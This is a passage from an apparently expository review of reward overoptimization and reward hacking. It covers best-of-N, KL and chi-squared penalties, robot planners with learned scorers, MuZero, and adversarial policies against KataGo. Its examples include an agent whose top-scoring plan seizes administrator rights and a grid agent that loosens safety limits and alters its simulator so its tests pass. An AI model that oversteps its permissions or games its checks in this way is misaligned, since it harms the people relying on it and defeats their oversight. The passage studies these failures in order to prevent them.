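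The multiplier grows only linearly with the score. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, it can't exceed 11. The usual KL penalty instead weights each plan by exp(score/β), which at the same β can favor a top-scoring plan over a zero-scoring one by a factor of about 22,000. Bakshi and Bose's robot controller weights its candidates by the same kind of exponential. Huang and colleagues note that the KL version can miss the best achievable regret whatever the value of β, which may partly explain why the penalty helped Gao and colleagues so little.

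Raising N doesn't loosen the cap, because β alone sets it. Extra samples only make the planner's choices match the intended distribution more closely. Once N is large enough, the regret is at most a constant times √(coverage × ε²) + β × coverage + ε²/β, which doesn't depend on N. Setting β to ε/√coverage balances the terms. In the example with a coverage of 16, that makes β 0.0025 and the cap about 400. A version of C with a prior of one in a million would then have at most a 0.04% chance of being executed, however highly the evaluator scored it. Best-of-N with a million draws could execute it 63% of the time.

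Designers rarely know ε or the coverage, so they have to tune β using some measure of the true reward. Huang and colleagues did this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini as the proposer. When a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters chose among 8,192 answers, best-of-N was 5.6% less accurate than a single answer from the proposer. The pessimistic method was 0.9% more accurate, a difference within the margin of error. With a stronger reward model of 7 billion parameters, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%.

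So the method prevented the damage from a bad evaluator but added nothing when the evaluator was good. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks had right-or-wrong answers, for which their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal. Other researchers build the caution into the reward model by lowering its scores where it is uncertain.

### How much search the training data can support

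Huang and colleagues treat ε as given, but designers can reduce it by collecting more data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how much further a planner can then usefully move from its proposer.

In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. The designers have M comparisons, each recording which of two responses is better. Any given response is relevant to a new prompt with probability p, so p measures how far the data carry over from one prompt to another. If the planner's KL divergence from the proposer is at most K, its average gain in true reward is at most

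σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. First, a proposer with no information about the rewards gets an average reward, and a planner that stays within a divergence of K from that proposer can beat it by at most σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so the planner can't do better than picking the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of that many normal variables is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the average.

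For example, with 300,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the logarithm is 8.7 and the gain can't exceed 4.2σ. Ten times as much data raises the logarithm to 11.0 and the limit to 4.7σ, only 12% higher. Aouad and colleagues advise setting K in proportion to log(pM), because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization. The safe distance from the proposer therefore grows only with the logarithm of the evaluator's data.

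How much more search this allows depends on the method. The KL divergence of best-of-N is roughly the logarithm of N, so when ten times the data raises K from 8.7 to 11.0, N can also rise tenfold, from about 16,000 to about 160,000. In the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues, however, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the same increase in K would allow only about 12% more steps.

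The formula gives a ceiling on the gain but doesn't show that the true reward falls beyond it. A planner that used the comparisons perfectly would stop improving, because it would treat every unfamiliar response as average. The fall comes from evaluators that give some unfamiliar responses high scores. Aouad and colleagues prove that a planner can achieve a gain with p√M in place of pM inside the logarithm. This is lower than the ceiling, so the safe N might grow only with the square root of the data.

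They tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. They trained evaluators of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of the gold model's comparisons. For each evaluator, they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward. For the smallest evaluator, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

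A curve in plain log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, so the data don't distinguish the two for that evaluator, though they favor √(log M) more clearly for the larger ones. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the fit dropped to around 95%. These results support the claim that extra data bring slowly diminishing returns, but they don't directly test the advice on how to set K.

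### When rare, extreme errors decide the outcome

Neither ε nor M determines whether the true value eventually falls. That depends on the largest errors and on which plans have them.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, meaning extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. It proves that if the scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the proposer.

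A policy can raise its average score while staying close to the proposer by making extremely high-scoring outputs slightly more common. Suppose the chance that a sample from the proposer scores above t is 1/t³, so scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion samples. Raising their total probability to 1% lifts the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence from the proposer of only 0.15. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 lifts the average by the same amount, with a KL divergence of 0.0003. The policy behaves almost exactly like the proposer, so its true value hardly changes if the high scores are errors and the true value isn't heavy-tailed.

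The chi-squared divergence doesn't have this problem. It is about 100,000 for the first policy and 100 million for the second. In general, if the scores have a finite variance, their average can rise by at most their standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so if the divergence is small, the change must also be small.

Light-tailed errors have the opposite effect if they are independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the KL penalty then raises the true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper bound. They checked two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, but samples of that size can't reveal a heavy tail that begins at one text in a billion, and the search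 covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

If errors are light-tailed, the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured need another cause. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true value. In their example, true values follow a standard normal distribution. The evaluator is exact for plans worth more than 1 or less than −1, but it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the mediocre plans in between. The errors average zero at every level of true value. Yet nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre plans, because only those have errors, so under hard selection the average true value of the selected plans returns to 0.

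*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens to best-of-N in each of these cases, assuming that true rewards have upper and lower limits.

| Error in the score | True value as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of true value | Rises towards the best possible |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed, independent | Returns to the proposer's average |
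| Normal, but largest on bad plans | Can end below the proposer's average |

With normal errors, each extra point of error is less likely than the last, so a very high score is increasingly strong evidence of a good plan. With heavy-tailed errors, once an error is already huge, an error one point larger is almost as likely, and an extreme score gives no information about the plan. In the last row, best-of-N moves towards whichever level of true value has the most variable scores, even if that level is the lowest. Gui and colleagues simulated this case and found an evaluator that failed despite ranking 83% of pairs correctly.

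That last row matters most for ordinary reward models, according to Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They consider tasks where each answer is right or wrong. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest score among the correct answers beats the highest score among the incorrect ones. If both sets of scores are normal, the average scores decide the contest when N is small, and the spreads decide it when N is large. Overoptimization occurs when correct answers have the higher average but incorrect answers have the wider spread. The incorrect answers catch up at roughly

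N* = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

If correct answers score 2 points higher on average than incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1, then N* is about 3,000 when the incorrect answers' standard deviation is 1.5 and about 7 when it is 2. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem and a language model, and found that incorrect answers' scores often did have the wider spread.

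Gui and colleagues found fewer failures when they examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, including maths, science questions and coding. In six of the 65 combinations, all in coding, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. Three reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, made the code worse as soon as N rose above 1. But these tests had only 32 answers per prompt, so a problem that starts at N = 3,000 couldn't have appeared.

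The term "heavy-tailed" can be confusing here because Hsu, Lei and Chen's *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses it to mean that many responses score close to the maximum of a bounded scale. Their method selects more cautiously when it finds that pattern. Yano and colleagues object that having many responses near the maximum does no harm if most of them are correct. The results of Gui and colleagues support this objection. The spread of the top scores was worse than guessing at predicting where a lower N would help, while the correctness of the top-scoring answers predicted it almost perfectly. The reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs was nearly as good a predictor.

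### Choosing N before the true value falls

If the true reward peaks at some N, designers can try to find that N and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a set of plans with both scores and true rewards. It converts each score to a percentile, then solves for the N at which one more draw would, on average, leave the true reward unchanged. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-N that sometimes picks a lower-scoring plan. In a synthetic test where the scores were wrong only for the highest-scoring answers, HedgeTune found the N at which the true reward peaked. For small reward models trained on partly mislabelled comparisons, Khalaf and colleagues found good settings with an ordinary search over possible values.

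HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one peak or trough as N changes. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded reward, which is too strong. Suppose plans are good only if their scores fall between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles or in the top millionth. Best-of-N then succeeds 93% of the time at N = 30, 3% at N = 30,000 and almost always at N = 10 million. Gui and colleagues prove a narrower version, in which the true reward from best-of-N has a single peak as N changes if the true reward plotted against the score percentile has one.

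Yano and colleagues offer a method that needs no true rewards. After at least 32 draws, it fits two bell curves to the scores, assumes that the higher one contains the correct answers, and stops sampling once N passes the estimated N*. With the reward model most prone to overoptimization, this saved computation and improved accuracy on the problems where best-of-N declined. Assuming that the higher-scoring group is correct would be dangerous for the backlog agent. Plan C scores 95 and repairing the scripts scores 60, so the method would treat versions of C as the correct answers.

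Checking the true value of top-scoring plans avoids that mistake but can't reveal plans that the test never draws. Gui and colleagues prove that plans in the top fraction δ of scores can change the average true value by at most about Nδ times the range of true values. At N = 1,000, the top millionth can therefore change it by at most about 0.1% of the range. A small N makes drawing such plans unlikely, which limits the damage they can do but also means that a test at that N would almost certainly miss them.

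## How have planners with learned evaluators behaved in experiments?

Bakshi and Bose measured how much an evaluator's errors harm a robot planner by comparing a learned scorer with the true reward. Searching harder usually helped the planner that had the true reward but usually hurt the one that had the learned score.

### The drawer that stayed shut

Two of their five main tasks use simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In the other three, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. In each task, the planner searched among noisy variations of a plan proposed by a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour.

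The scorers learned from comparisons in which a labeller picked the better of two short clips. Crowd workers had labelled 2,000 pairs for each walker, and their choices matched the true ranking for 73% of pairs on HalfCheetah and 64% on Hopper. For the arm, most labels came from a program that sometimes picked the wrong clip. Bakshi and Bose also labelled several hundred pairs without knowing which clip had the higher true reward.

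The table gives the average true return, which is the total true reward in a run. Gentle search uses a temperature of 3, and hard search uses 0.01.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Learned scorer, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
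| Learned scorer, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Perfect scorer, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

The scorer trained on human labels gave the worst result. Hard search with it opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in 10 of 10 without a planner. Yet the labels matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the labeller felt able to decide, and the scorer's accuracy on held-out labels was 0.97, the highest in the study.

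On Hopper, some of the loss came from the planner's short horizon rather than from the scorer. The planner looked only 20 steps ahead, so even with the true reward it chose motions that made the robot fall later.

Search with a learned scorer helped on the window task, regardless of the number of labels. Hard search raised the true return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392. Adding noise to the cloned policy's plan did little harm there, and the scorer picked out variations that more than made up for it. On the other tasks the noise did more harm, and the scorers recovered only part of the loss.

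More labels stopped harder search from lowering the return on the drawer task, but not on the plate task. With 2,000 synthetic labels, going from gentle to hard search raised the drawer return from 899 to 948 but cut the plate return from 977 to 319.

Failures also occurred when the planner used a learned model of the physics instead of the exact simulator. Hard search cut the drawer return from 842 to 650 with the learned scorer, while the return reached 1,013 with the perfect scorer.

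### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

Held-out pairs come from the same recordings as the training pairs, whereas the planner chooses among 256 small variations on one plan. A scorer can therefore do well on held-out pairs but rank the planner's proposals badly. The drawer scorer with 500 labels got 88% of held-out pairs right, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's proposals. The Hopper scorer looked much worse on the labelled data, where its correlation with the true reward at each step was 0.08, but its correlation on the planner's proposals was 0.66.

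With the human labels, the problem came from pairs that were hard to tell apart. The labeller answered "can't tell" for 55 of the 300 drawer pairs, and the 97.6% accuracy figure leaves these out. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, or dropped 55 pairs at random instead, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept only the pairs the labeller had decided, it never opened the drawer, even with those pairs in their true order. A planner that compares near-identical plans needs the close comparisons, which are the ones people find hardest to make.

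In the recorded runs, the arm failed in two ways. With synthetic labels, it moved to a corner of the workspace that the data never covered and stayed there because the scorer rated that corner highly. With human labels, it pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

A camera-based scorer was no better than the ordinary one. Both scored 87% on held-out pairs, and hard search using the camera-based scorer opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs.

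### How far a planner can safely move

Bakshi and Bose also prove how large the gap between the estimated and the true gain can be. Let e be the scorer's error on a plan, and σ the standard deviation of e across the proposals. Only the spread matters, because an error that is the same for every plan doesn't change which one wins. Let w be the factor by which the search multiplies a plan's weight. The gap between the estimated and the true gain is then the average, over all the proposals, of (w − 1) times (e minus its mean). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

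σ × s,

where s is the square root of the chi-squared divergence from the proposals. They call s the distance moved. It is 0 if all plans keep equal weight, about 1.7 if the planner spreads its weight over the best 64 of 256 plans, and √255, or about 16, if it puts everything on the best one. No smaller bound holds for every error with that spread. Like the best-of-N regret bound of Huang and colleagues, it grows with the square root of N under hard search.

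Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a root-mean-square error of σ. The best of 256 plans then scores about 2.8 above average, but up to 16σ of that could be error. Choosing it is guaranteed to beat the average plan only if σ is below about 0.18, which requires a correlation of about 0.98 between scores and true returns. The drawer scorer's correlation was only 0.07.

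Sampling more plans weakens the guarantee. With 10,000 plans, the top score rises to about 3.9 above average, but the possible error grows to 100σ.

A planner that moves less can use a much weaker scorer. If the errors are less spread out than the scores, chi-squared weighting, in the same form that Huang and colleagues use, gives the best guarantee. The right temperature λ satisfies λ × s = σ. If the errors are at least as spread out as the scores, no choice of weights guarantees a gain, and the safest option is not to search.

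The planner can compute λ and s from its own weights, but it needs an estimate of σ. Disagreement among several scorers underestimated σ by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels make the same mistakes.

### Calibrating on the planner's own proposals

Bakshi and Bose's calibrated rule estimates σ from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. A person judges which plan in each pair is better, though most of the tests used the true reward instead. If c is the share of pairs that the scorer orders the same way, the estimated correlation is ρ = sin(π(c − ½)). The estimate of σ is then the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − ρ²).

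For normally distributed scores, the rule then allows these distances:

| Pairs the scorer orders correctly | Estimated correlation | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.31 | 0.6 |
| 75 of 100 | 0.71 | 1.1 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.95 | 2.7 |

Even a scorer that gets 90 pairs right doesn't earn anything close to the distance of 16 that hard search covers.

With scorers trained on pairs ranked by the true reward, the rule succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks and kept 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return. Hard search with the same scorers opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs and moved the plate to its target in 6 of 10. With scorers trained on human labels, the rule allowed no search, and the drawer opened in every run.

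This caution lowers returns where search helps. On HalfCheetah the rule scored 357, while gentle search with a single learned scorer reached 480. The rule also lost some of the gain on the window task. On the four tasks in which the arm opens the drawer or slides the plate, or a robot walks, the rule beat the cloned policy running alone only on Hopper, by 539 to 502. The rule's main benefit in these experiments was to identify when the planner should stop relying on the scorer, and a designer who already knew that could have skipped the planner.

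The rule also depends on who ranks the 100 pairs. When one researcher ranked them for a scorer trained on that researcher's own labels, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer, and the planner opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. The other researcher's rankings led to almost no search and 10 successes in 10 runs. Both researchers had called about 70% of the pairs ties, so the remaining pairs were the easy ones and made the scorer look better than it was. Correcting for the ties raised the first researcher's result to 10 out of 10. This kind of correction cannot reveal mistakes that the labeller and the scorer share.

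The bound applies to the choice among proposals at a single step, judged over the next 20 steps, so it doesn't cover losses that appear only over a whole run. On the plate task, the planner's choices still looked like gains over 20 steps while the return for the whole run collapsed.

The biggest improvement came from repairing the evaluator. Bakshi and Bose used half of the 500 drawer labels on clips of the planner's own behaviour, which raised the return under hard search from 504 to 834. When they also used five scorers and subtracted the scorers' disagreement from the average score, the return reached 975, with 10 successes out of 10. This is higher than the cloned policy's 898 and about the same as the return with 2,000 ordinary labels. They tried this on only one task, but there it made hard search worth using, which the calibrated rule couldn't do.

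### Robot actions scored by a faulty simulator

Small scorers trained on a few hundred labels may be unusually easy to fool. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a much more capable proposer, π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. The 60 test cases come from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark in which a simulated robot has to finish household jobs safely, for example without hitting obstacles or people's hands.

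At each decision, π0.5 proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions. A physics simulator predicted where each sequence would lead over the next five control steps and scored the sequence, half on safety and half on progress. The researchers then made three faulty versions of this simulator. One misplaced objects, typically by around 10 cm along each axis. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The robot always acted under the correct physics.

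| | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, faulty simulators (pooled) | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, correct simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Across all the cases, selection with a faulty simulator still helped slightly, though the improvement is small enough to be chance. The simulators' errors hurt safety more than task performance, since selection achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

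Some individual results look far worse. In the hardest tasks near people, with the over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as N went from 30 to 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda, safe completion fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. But Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and each soda figure comes from ten runs. When they repeated the tests near people with more runs, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%. A similar decline in one group of obstacle tasks was weaker the second time.

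Their count of missed dangers is better evidence of a general problem. For decisions where they had saved all 75 proposals, they discarded every proposal that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, then picked the remaining one with the best progress score. With misplaced objects, the number of unsafe actions that got through rose from 95 when the planner considered 5 proposals to 161 when it considered 75. A larger batch contains more actions whose danger the simulator can't detect. Filtering on its predictions can't remove these actions, and some of them also have very high progress scores.

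Selecting proposals less strictly by score helped a little. When the planner chose at random among the high-scoring proposals, with better odds for higher scores, safe completion rose by about 4 points for both kinds of faulty arm response, and violations fell by 2 to 3 points. The improvement was smaller with misplaced objects.

The researchers also adjusted the weights on safety and progress to maximize the true score on saved decisions. For misplaced objects, the fitted weight on safety was zero, presumably because the safety predictions were too noisy to be useful. Safe completion rose by about 2 points, but the share of runs with a violation also rose by almost 1 point. A designer who tunes a planner for average performance could accidentally turn off its safety score this way.

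### MuZero without its prior

Both of these studies kept the proposer the same and changed the evaluator. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) did the reverse. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, isn't given the rules of its environment, so it learns a model that predicts the reward and value of imagined moves. This model performs much of the evaluation, because a plan scores well if the model predicts that it will be rewarded.

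The researchers trained 80 agents across three environments: Lunar Lander, the Atari game Breakout, and Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole. They first checked how well each agent's model predicted the rewards of every possible short sequence of actions. The predictions were less accurate for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

They then replaced the policy prior with a uniform one, so the search treated all actions as equally plausible. They also removed the value network to isolate the learned model, and instead scored positions by simulating random actions in it. With the uniform prior, search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but far less well than the same search with the true rules.

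A good prior speeds up any search, so this alone doesn't show that the prior protects the planner from errors. But extra simulations soon made up for the missing prior when the planner used the true rules, and did so much more slowly when it used the learned model, except in Breakout. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues also found that errors on the paths the search followed were smaller with the prior than without it.

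MuZero's prior learns to imitate the program's past choices, which also provide the model's training data. The prior therefore favours the kinds of plans on which the model has had the most training. A prior that designers chose for another reason, such as avoiding changes to access rights, wouldn't necessarily do so.

The prior also couldn't make the learned model good. In Breakout, planning with the model never beat simply following the prior. Accurate scoring also matters when the proposals are reasonable. In *pico-WAM* (2026), a study of planning with a small learned model, exact scoring improved control even though the proposals still came from the model.

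Later work on robot control found a related problem in how planners learn values. In TD-MPC2, a widely used planner, the value function estimates how well the prior would do if it acted alone, but the training data come from the planner. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the robot then rarely visits the states where the prior's values are too high, so training doesn't correct them. The value function overestimated by 15% for a simple hopping robot and by 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61 control dimensions. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding a planner to another agent, MR.Q, led to overestimated values in nearly every environment.

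Making the prior and the planner more alike reduces these errors. Lin, Wang and colleagues penalise the prior for straying from actions the planner has taken. *DPMPC* (Ye and Elsheikh, 2026) trains a more flexible prior to reproduce the planner's whole range of choices, and gets more accurate values than methods with simpler priors. Because both methods move the prior towards the planner, a designer who was using the prior to keep certain plans rare would lose that protection if the planner kept choosing them.

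*Skill-JEPA* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for starting a search near the training data. The learned model's average error on the first candidates a planner draws is at most its error on the training data plus a penalty for the mismatch between the distributions of the candidates and the training data. This bound no longer applies directly once the planner starts shifting its search towards the candidates with the best scores.

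A model can also be wrong about a situation and still score it correctly. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that MuZero often represents future positions inaccurately. In the board game Gomoku, its search continued past the end of the game into positions that can't exist, but its value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps beyond the end.

### Rare plans that weren't overrated

*Searching Beyond the Data* (Segan, Pysher and colleagues, 2026) found that an evaluator for the online game Heroes of the Storm was no worse on unfamiliar plans than on familiar ones. The case for keeping search close to familiar plans assumes that evaluators are worse on unfamiliar ones. Before each match, two teams take turns choosing five characters each. The researchers trained a network on 1.94 million of these drafts to predict the winner, then used tree search to pick teams that the network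 rated highly.

The search often chose combinations that were rare in the data. Of its teams, 63% included a trio of characters that people had played together fewer than 25 times, compared with about 5% of human teams. But on 260,539 later matches, the network was no less accurate on rare human teams than on common ones. Its clearest error was a winner's curse, in which the tenth of teams whose combinations it rated highest won about 1.4 percentage points less often than predicted. This error was equally large for rare and common teams.

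To measure how much the network's errors hurt the search, Segan and colleagues built simulated versions of the game where they knew every team's true strength. Replacing the network's estimates with the true strengths raised the search's win rate by 1.6 points. Forbidding picks that created a rare trio lowered it by 2.6 points, so the limit did more harm than the errors. The limit lowered the win rate by 3.0 points even when the search used the true strengths, because many rare teams are good. For the limit not to lower the win rate, rare teams would have to be about 4.5 points worse than the network predicted, but the real matches suggest that the difference is at most about 2.

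The performance loss fell to 1.1 points when the researchers trained the prior under the same limit, since it then learned to choose well among the permitted teams. But training alone didn't keep the search within the limit. When the researchers removed the limit during play, 45% of the teams again included a rare trio.

These rare teams were not very unusual. Of the 17,200 teams that the search drafted, only one included a trio that nobody had played in the training data. People also chose every team in the real matches, presumably for a reason, so we can't tell from those matches how accurate the network is on teams that only a search would pick. But MuZero with a uniform prior considered sequences that no sensible player would try. The two results are compatible if evaluators are accurate on slightly unusual plans and inaccurate on very unusual ones.

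The stakes also differ. An overrated team loses slightly more often, so a limit that loses more than 1.6 points isn't worth having. For the backlog agent, one overrated plan could give it control of the company's systems, and the company might accept a lower average to avoid that.

### Can more search repair a value error?

Go is a good test of whether extra search can overcome a bad evaluator, because the best programs are far stronger than any human and can be set to search for any length of time. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program.

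Their first adversary beat KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. The researchers responded by limiting the proposer, barring KataGo from passing unless all its remaining legal moves were inside territory it had already secured. The adversary then lost all of its next 1,000 games.

But a new adversary trained against the protected version of KataGo exploited a different weakness. It lets KataGo form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it.

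More search reduced KataGo's losses, but slowly. With 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it stronger than the best human players, it lost 97% of its games to the new adversary. It lost 82% with a million simulations and 72% with 10 million, although these two figures come from only 50 games each. At 10 million, a single move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

KataGo's developers then added positions with such rings to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against the updated program and against two other defended versions. The results with more search were mixed:

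| Defended program | Adversary's wins | Simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence, final adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| The same program, a separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| The same program, the same separate adversary | 4% | 4,096 |
| A program with a different kind of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

Search thus almost eliminated one attack, but others still worked at more than 100 times the search budget at which that attack had succeeded. In these games an opponent steers the program towards its worst errors, so the losses are weak evidence of how often such errors come up in ordinary play. But they show that a program can play far better than any human and still have large errors that a huge amount of search doesn't fix.

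More search made KataGo safer but Bakshi and Bose's robots worse, probably because KataGo uses the extra search to look further ahead, towards positions where the capture is easier to see. At the end of the game, the rules also determine the score exactly. The robot planner always looked 20 steps ahead, so more search only made it follow the same flawed scores more closely.

Like KataGo, the backlog agent could benefit from looking further ahead if it could try each repair on a copy of the system and see which transfers finished. This would correct a wrong estimate of how many transfers a plan completes, but it wouldn't lower plan C's score, because it would confirm that taking administrator rights gets the transfers done.

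## Can an evaluator be made good enough for unrestricted search?

If looking further ahead won't lower plan C's score, the company has to change what the score measures. To search without limits, it needs an evaluator that ranks plans correctly however strange they are. Several theorems imply that no such evaluator exists, or that specifying one would take an impractically large amount of information. How much these theorems matter depends on whether their assumptions fit real planners.

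### When a better score can mean a worse plan

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a designer can safely replace the true reward with a proxy, an approximation such as a learned score. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. They call the two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. When every policy is allowed, the pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

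The result is so strict because a policy can choose randomly among actions. Suppose the company values asking for permissions (B) at 1, repairing the scripts (A) at 0.5 and taking administrator rights (C) at 0. The evaluator scores them 1, 0.2 and 0, which ranks them in the same order. A policy that picks B 30% of the time and C 70% of the time is worth 0.3 to the company on average, less than the 0.5 it would get from A. But the policy's average score is also 0.3, which is higher than A's score of 0.2. A planner that switched from A to this policy would raise its score and leave the company worse off. The evaluator can rule out every such case only by giving A exactly 0.5.

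Limiting the search to a finite list of policies helps. Excluding policies with poor proxy scores or allowing only nearly deterministic ones doesn't, because both sets still leave room for small random variations in every direction. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples with a finite list, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and the owner values each room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen.

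A theorem shows that for almost any finite list, there is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, but it doesn't show that training would find that proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a technical condition in the theorem and proves a similar impossibility result for learned models of the environment. For those models, a finite list doesn't provide the same guarantee.

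Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must restrict the policies, control the optimisation, or stop relying on reward maximisation. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict. In the example above, a planner that took the top score would choose B and do no harm. Their definition also ignores the size of the loss, so it treats a slightly worse repair and a company-wide disaster alike.

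### How much an incomplete score can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show when the loss becomes large. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of them. If optimisation settles on a final state, it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, because taking resources from those attributes always leaves more for the ones the proxy includes.

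Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If no amount can fall below zero, a system that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1.

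That loss is limited because the neglected attributes can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if a neglected attribute can fall far enough. They assume that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while overall utility stays above a fixed level. The danger from the backlog agent therefore depends on how much damage it can do to what the score omits.

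A score can also fail by rewarding a useful means as if it were an end. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the real goal gives a reward of M, but the agent then spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can get that reward again. If the proxy also gives M/20 per step for being in a helpful intermediate state, the agent scores highest by staying there forever. If each trip to the goal took 100 steps, for instance, the trips would earn only M/100 per step. Similarly, an evaluator that gave a little credit for holding wide permissions could lead a strong planner to collect permissions and neglect the transfers.

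### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to show that almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes becomes catastrophic once the agent is capable enough. In their example, a coding agent manages an energy grid and gets a better score for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It also alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

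They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained network has no knowledge of the world, so it probably falls over and does little damage. A superintelligent robot that maximises the output of an untrained network has good knowledge of the world but an arbitrary goal, and it might rearrange everything to achieve it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the performance of these two robots.

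*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) revises the definition. The upper level is now the value if nobody deploys an agent. The lower level is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as a Minecraft world of random blocks where a city used to be. The degree of catastrophe is how far the agent lowers the value from the upper level towards the lower one. In a small grid world with levels of 7.8 and 0, an agent that achieves 3.9 has gone halfway. By this measure, a robot that knocks over a vase does harm without causing a catastrophe.

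The information bound uses the earlier definition. It says that a safe proxy must carry at least this many bits about the designer's preferences:

(1/attainability) × KL(Bern(threshold) ‖ Bern(baseline)).

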